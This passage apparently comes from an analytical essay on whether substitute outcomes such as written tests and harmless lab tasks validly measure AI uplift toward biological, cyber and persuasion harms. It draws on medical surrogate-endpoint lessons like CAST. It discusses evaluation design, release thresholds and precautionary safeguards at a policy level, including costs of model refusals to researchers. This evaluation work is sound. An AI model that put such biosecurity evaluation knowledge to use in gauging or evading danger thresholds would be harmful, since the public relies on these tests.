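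The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He would call something a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the real outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions:

- The treatment affects the real outcome.
- The treatment affects the substitute.
- The substitute predicts the real outcome.
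- The substitute captures the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome.

The last condition means that once we know someone's result on the substitute, also knowing whether they had the treatment does not help us predict their real outcome. The table applies this condition to an invented trial in which the substitute is a written test and the real outcome is a laboratory task.

| | Without AI | With AI, if a pass means the same | With AI, if some people copy answers |
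|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the written test | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Complete the laboratory task, among those who pass | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Complete the laboratory task, among those who fail | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Complete the laboratory task, among everyone | 18% | 34% | 16% |

If people copy answers from the AI, it triples the pass rate while laboratory success falls slightly. People who pass still do better in the laboratory than people who fail, so the test would look like a reasonable predictor within both the group with AI and the group without it. Uplift trials are especially prone to this problem because the AI being studied can supply the answers that researchers treat as evidence of skill.

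*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that a single trial rarely has enough participants to verify the last condition. Statisticians therefore began comparing treatment effects across many trials.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Heart attack survivors who have many early extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

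The researchers first gave patients the drugs to see whose extra beats would stop. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 patients who responded to a drug or a placebo, so the substitute outcome had already improved in everyone they compared. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), with about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs should have prevented, were also more common among patients taking them.

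Philosophers of medicine disagree about what to learn from this case. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the usual reading, by Howick, that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case is not enough to justify preferring one kind of evidence to the other. Both readings give reason for care with AI. An argument about mechanism can be wrong, and the people who make it may have money at stake, since companies often test their own models.

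### How far each domain can run the test

Persuasion researchers can compare effects on attitudes with effects on real acts, and in the petition experiments the two were almost unrelated across chatbot conditions. Attitude ratings also failed Prentice's standard in the way that matters most for safety, because someone who measured only attitudes could have dismissed strategies that clearly raised signing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even the real acts they measured required little of participants, and they call for tests of higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination. It is still unknown whether signatures predict more demanding acts.

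Cyber researchers could randomly assign participants one of several AI systems and check whether the systems that helped most on short capture-the-flag challenges also helped most on a cyber range, which simulates a whole network. The ranking might change if the network's defenders responded to alarms, because a fast, noisy agent could beat a slow, quiet one on an undefended range but lose to it on a defended one. Researchers could extend the comparison to a real system with the owner's consent.

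In biology, substitute tests range from written questions to harmless laboratory tasks, and so far their results don't agree well. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet beginners with access to o3 and other leading models did not complete the laboratory workflow more often than those without. But this is a single comparison between a model's score and people's performance. To learn whether AI's effect on written answers predicts its effect on laboratory work, researchers would need several trials, each measuring the same people on both.

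Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more careful way to choose harmless stand-in tasks. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and use a stand-in to draw conclusions about dangerous tasks only if it first predicts performance on similar tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it should explain at least 25% of the variation in that performance. This threshold is low, since it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, well inside the range that the cancer review counted as low. It also applies to performance rather than to the effect of AI on performance, and CAST showed how different those can be.

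They also propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier uplift trials. This would save a lot of time if it worked, but fitting the formula takes many trials. With two laboratory trials, one of which had ten participants, researchers could make almost any benchmark appear to predict uplift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real-world harm as unsolved, partly because real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

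### What the last step rests on

No trial can compare harmless laboratory work with making a weapon, so the case for using one as a substitute for the other has to rest on the steps each involves. Making a harmless virus requires some of the same physical work as making a dangerous one. If every route to the dangerous virus includes work at least as hard as making the harmless one, people who fail to make the harmless virus would also fail to make the dangerous one.

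This argument limits how many percentage points AI could add to the chance of success, but not how many times more likely AI could make it. In the largest laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, so the true rate for such people could be as high as about 13%. If the argument holds, AI could add at most about 13 percentage points to their chance of completing the dangerous task in the same time and with the same models. But AI might help with steps that the trial left out, and a rise from 0.1% to 1% would make success ten times as likely while staying within this limit.

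The argument also assumes that nobody finds an easier route, gets help from a skilled friend or keeps trying for a year. Specialists can judge how plausible these assumptions are, but their judgement doesn't replace the comparison that medicine requires.

Medicine has faced a similar problem because researchers can't deliberately expose volunteers to a lethal agent to test an antidote. The American drug regulator's *Animal Rule Summary* explains when the FDA will accept evidence of effectiveness from animals instead. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the agent does harm and how the product prevents it. The effect must usually appear in more than one species, and the outcome measured in animals must clearly relate to the benefit wanted in people, such as survival. The company must tell patients that the evidence came from animals, and study the product in real use if an emergency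 makes that feasible and ethical.

Biology trials could follow the same principles. Researchers could look for the same effect with several harmless stand-ins, explain how each relates to the feared task, and state that nobody has tested the last step. The comparison with animal studies is imperfect, because those can use the real agent on a substitute patient, while uplift trials use real people and a substitute agent. Still, an effect found with only one stand-in would be a poor basis for a decision.

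### Does the persuasion result carry over to biology?

The petition experiments show that a plausible substitute can rank conditions wrongly. Researchers measured attitudes and signatures in the same people, on the same subject, within minutes of each other, and the attitude ratings still did not identify the most effective strategies. A written biology test is further removed from laboratory work in all three respects. In the petition experiments, information changed attitudes more than it changed action. Scores on written tests may likewise depend more on finding information than success in the laboratory does. If so, the model with the best test score may not be the one that helps people most in the laboratory.

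The main objection to using belief change as a substitute for action is that changing a belief and prompting an act are different psychological processes. In the petition experiments, the people whose beliefs changed were also mostly not the people who were moved to act. But a laboratory step can be a physical part of the harmful task. Growing a virus in cells requires keeping the cells alive, so someone who can't do that can't complete the task by that method.

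This objection seems right about laboratory steps, but it doesn't apply to written tests, because a beginner can fail the test and still do the work by following a video. It also shows only that a step is necessary, not that it is the bottleneck.

We can't infer much about biology from the petition results, since they don't rule out a useful correlation even in persuasion. Even within medicine, evidence for a surrogate often fails to transfer between drugs or diseases, and evidence against one calls for the same caution. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending CAST's result from heart attack survivors to patients with other heart conditions without direct data. The persuasion result is a good reason to test biology's substitute outcomes, but it is weak evidence that they will fail.

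### Trials as the best single source

Righetti calls trial results "first among equals". A trial tests what people do with a model's advice. The 2025 laboratory trial was informative because it contradicted most experts' predictions. It also showed how rarely beginners succeed without AI, a rate experts had disagreed about.

He does not claim that a trial measures the true size of the danger. A trial may underestimate the danger because participants are slow to learn how to use AI, or because outsiders build better tools around a model months after its release. It may overestimate the danger if, for instance, the organisers provide a working laboratory and switch off the safeguards. He therefore wants policymakers to consider all the available evidence, and researchers to publish their methods and record predictions in advance.

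Repeating the first trial with well-trained users and better tools would show how much it underestimated uplift. If these users gained far more from the same models, decision-makers should give ordinary trials less weight. Trials would also become less necessary if a benchmark correctly predicted the laboratory effects of several successive models.

### Description instead of significance tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people and settings vary too much and uplift is too hard to measure. They would rather record each mistake, each success and how people use the AI at every stage. For example, they observed that a chatbot invented buttons on laboratory equipment. This suggested a safeguard that a significance test would not have, namely that models could refuse to give instructions for operating such equipment.

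This approach has another advantage that they don't mention. Its last step rests on an argument about mechanism, so it can use evidence of how AI helps. If AI mainly helps people recognise unhealthy cells, specialists can ask whether the dangerous task also requires that skill, which they couldn't do with a success rate alone.

But description can't show that AI caused what the observers saw. With five people in each group, an apparent pattern may reflect one unusually capable participant. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the number of participants on the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for about 100 people. That rule is weak, because something that happens to 1% of people has only about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a group of 100.

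They also want a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that success with AI is easy to detect. This works if AI helps a great deal, but otherwise it risks a floor effect, where nearly everyone fails with or without AI. They propose dividing the task into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier part, which would reduce this risk.

A large trial can include both description and a control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours estimates of the size of an effect over yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers can test a description by checking whether it predicts something new. For example, if observers say that invented equipment details hold people back, correcting those details should raise success in the next trial.

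### A threshold fixed in advance

A company eventually has to decide whether to release a model, and a description doesn't give it a threshold for that decision. Gupta and colleagues therefore set a rule beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. They count uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality improves by at least 10% of its range and the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures. This must hold both for people who plan with AI from the start and for people who use it to revise a plan.

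They conclude that there is uplift overall only if several further conditions are met. For example, experts must rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases, and the plans' estimated chances of success must exceed thresholds based on how often real attempts have succeeded. In the biological part, which had 139 participants, 19% of the ratings reached expert level, but the estimated chances of success were too low and the plans did not improve materially.

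A rule that requires so much at once is better at avoiding false alarms than at avoiding missed dangers. Under it, a rise of five percentage points in the estimated chance of success would not count as material, however severe the harm. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates are projections. Virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial, so there is reason to doubt that such estimates are comparable to the success rates of real attempts.

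Researchers could check this safely by having experts grade plans for harmless laboratory tasks, then having people follow those plans and recording how many succeed. If the experts' estimates matched the results, the thresholds would mean much more. If they were several times too high or too low, a company should not base a release decision on those estimates.

When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues would require an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude an effect larger than a limit fixed in advance. For the primary endpoint of the 2025 trial, the data exclude a fivefold increase, their example of the smallest effect of concern, but not a doubling. The same result could therefore count as evidence of safety if the limit were fivefold but as inconclusive if it were twofold.

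### Experts before beginners

Some critics of the laboratory trial argue that it studied the wrong people, because experts can judge a model's answers and so should benefit from a new model before beginners do. By the time a trial finds uplift among beginners, experts may have had it for years. Past attacks fit this concern, since people with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

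The usual reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On these rough numbers, raising beginners' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would add as much expected harm as raising experts' chance by 15 points, if each success did the same damage.

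This reply shows that beginners could matter more, but a trial of beginners can't settle the question because an affordable trial could detect a gain of 15 points but not one of 0.01. Critics suggest having each expert complete similar tasks with and without AI, in random order, so that differences in experience matter less. The case for studying experts first would be much weaker if experts gained nothing from models that clearly helped beginners. Expert trials would provide the early warning that critics expect if experts gained from earlier models than beginners did.

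However, choosing a substitute outcome would be harder in trials with experts. They can already do routine laboratory work, so we would learn little from testing them on it. AI might help them with the difficult steps, but those are also the steps for which a safe substitute is hardest to find.

### Precaution before proof

If nobody can measure the last step, waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting for an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is also difficult to show with high confidence that a model can't do a dangerous task, because its performance depends so much on the examples and prompts used. This is the argument for tightening safeguards before there is proof either way.

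One method is to act before a model reaches the level developers fear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety buffers, where a warning result comes a set number of months, or a set amount of computing power, before the expected danger. This allows for the time between tests, but the size of the buffer is a guess unless someone has checked how soon real ability follows the warning signs.

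Righetti adds that safeguards can take months to build, so a company that starts after an alarming trial will be late. Using them early also lets developers find weaknesses and reduce refusals of legitimate scientific questions. He treats developing safeguards and requiring them to work reliably as separate decisions, and thinks companies should consider beforehand which results would trigger each.

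Precaution has drawbacks, especially for researchers whose work a model refuses to help with. It can also become impossible to argue against if no result would ever justify relaxing it, so its supporters should say what would change their minds. Good evidence that safeguards seriously delay vaccine research would count against precaution. So would large trials that used several substitute outcomes and ruled out even a small gain for both beginners and trained biologists, although they would not test the argument about the last step.
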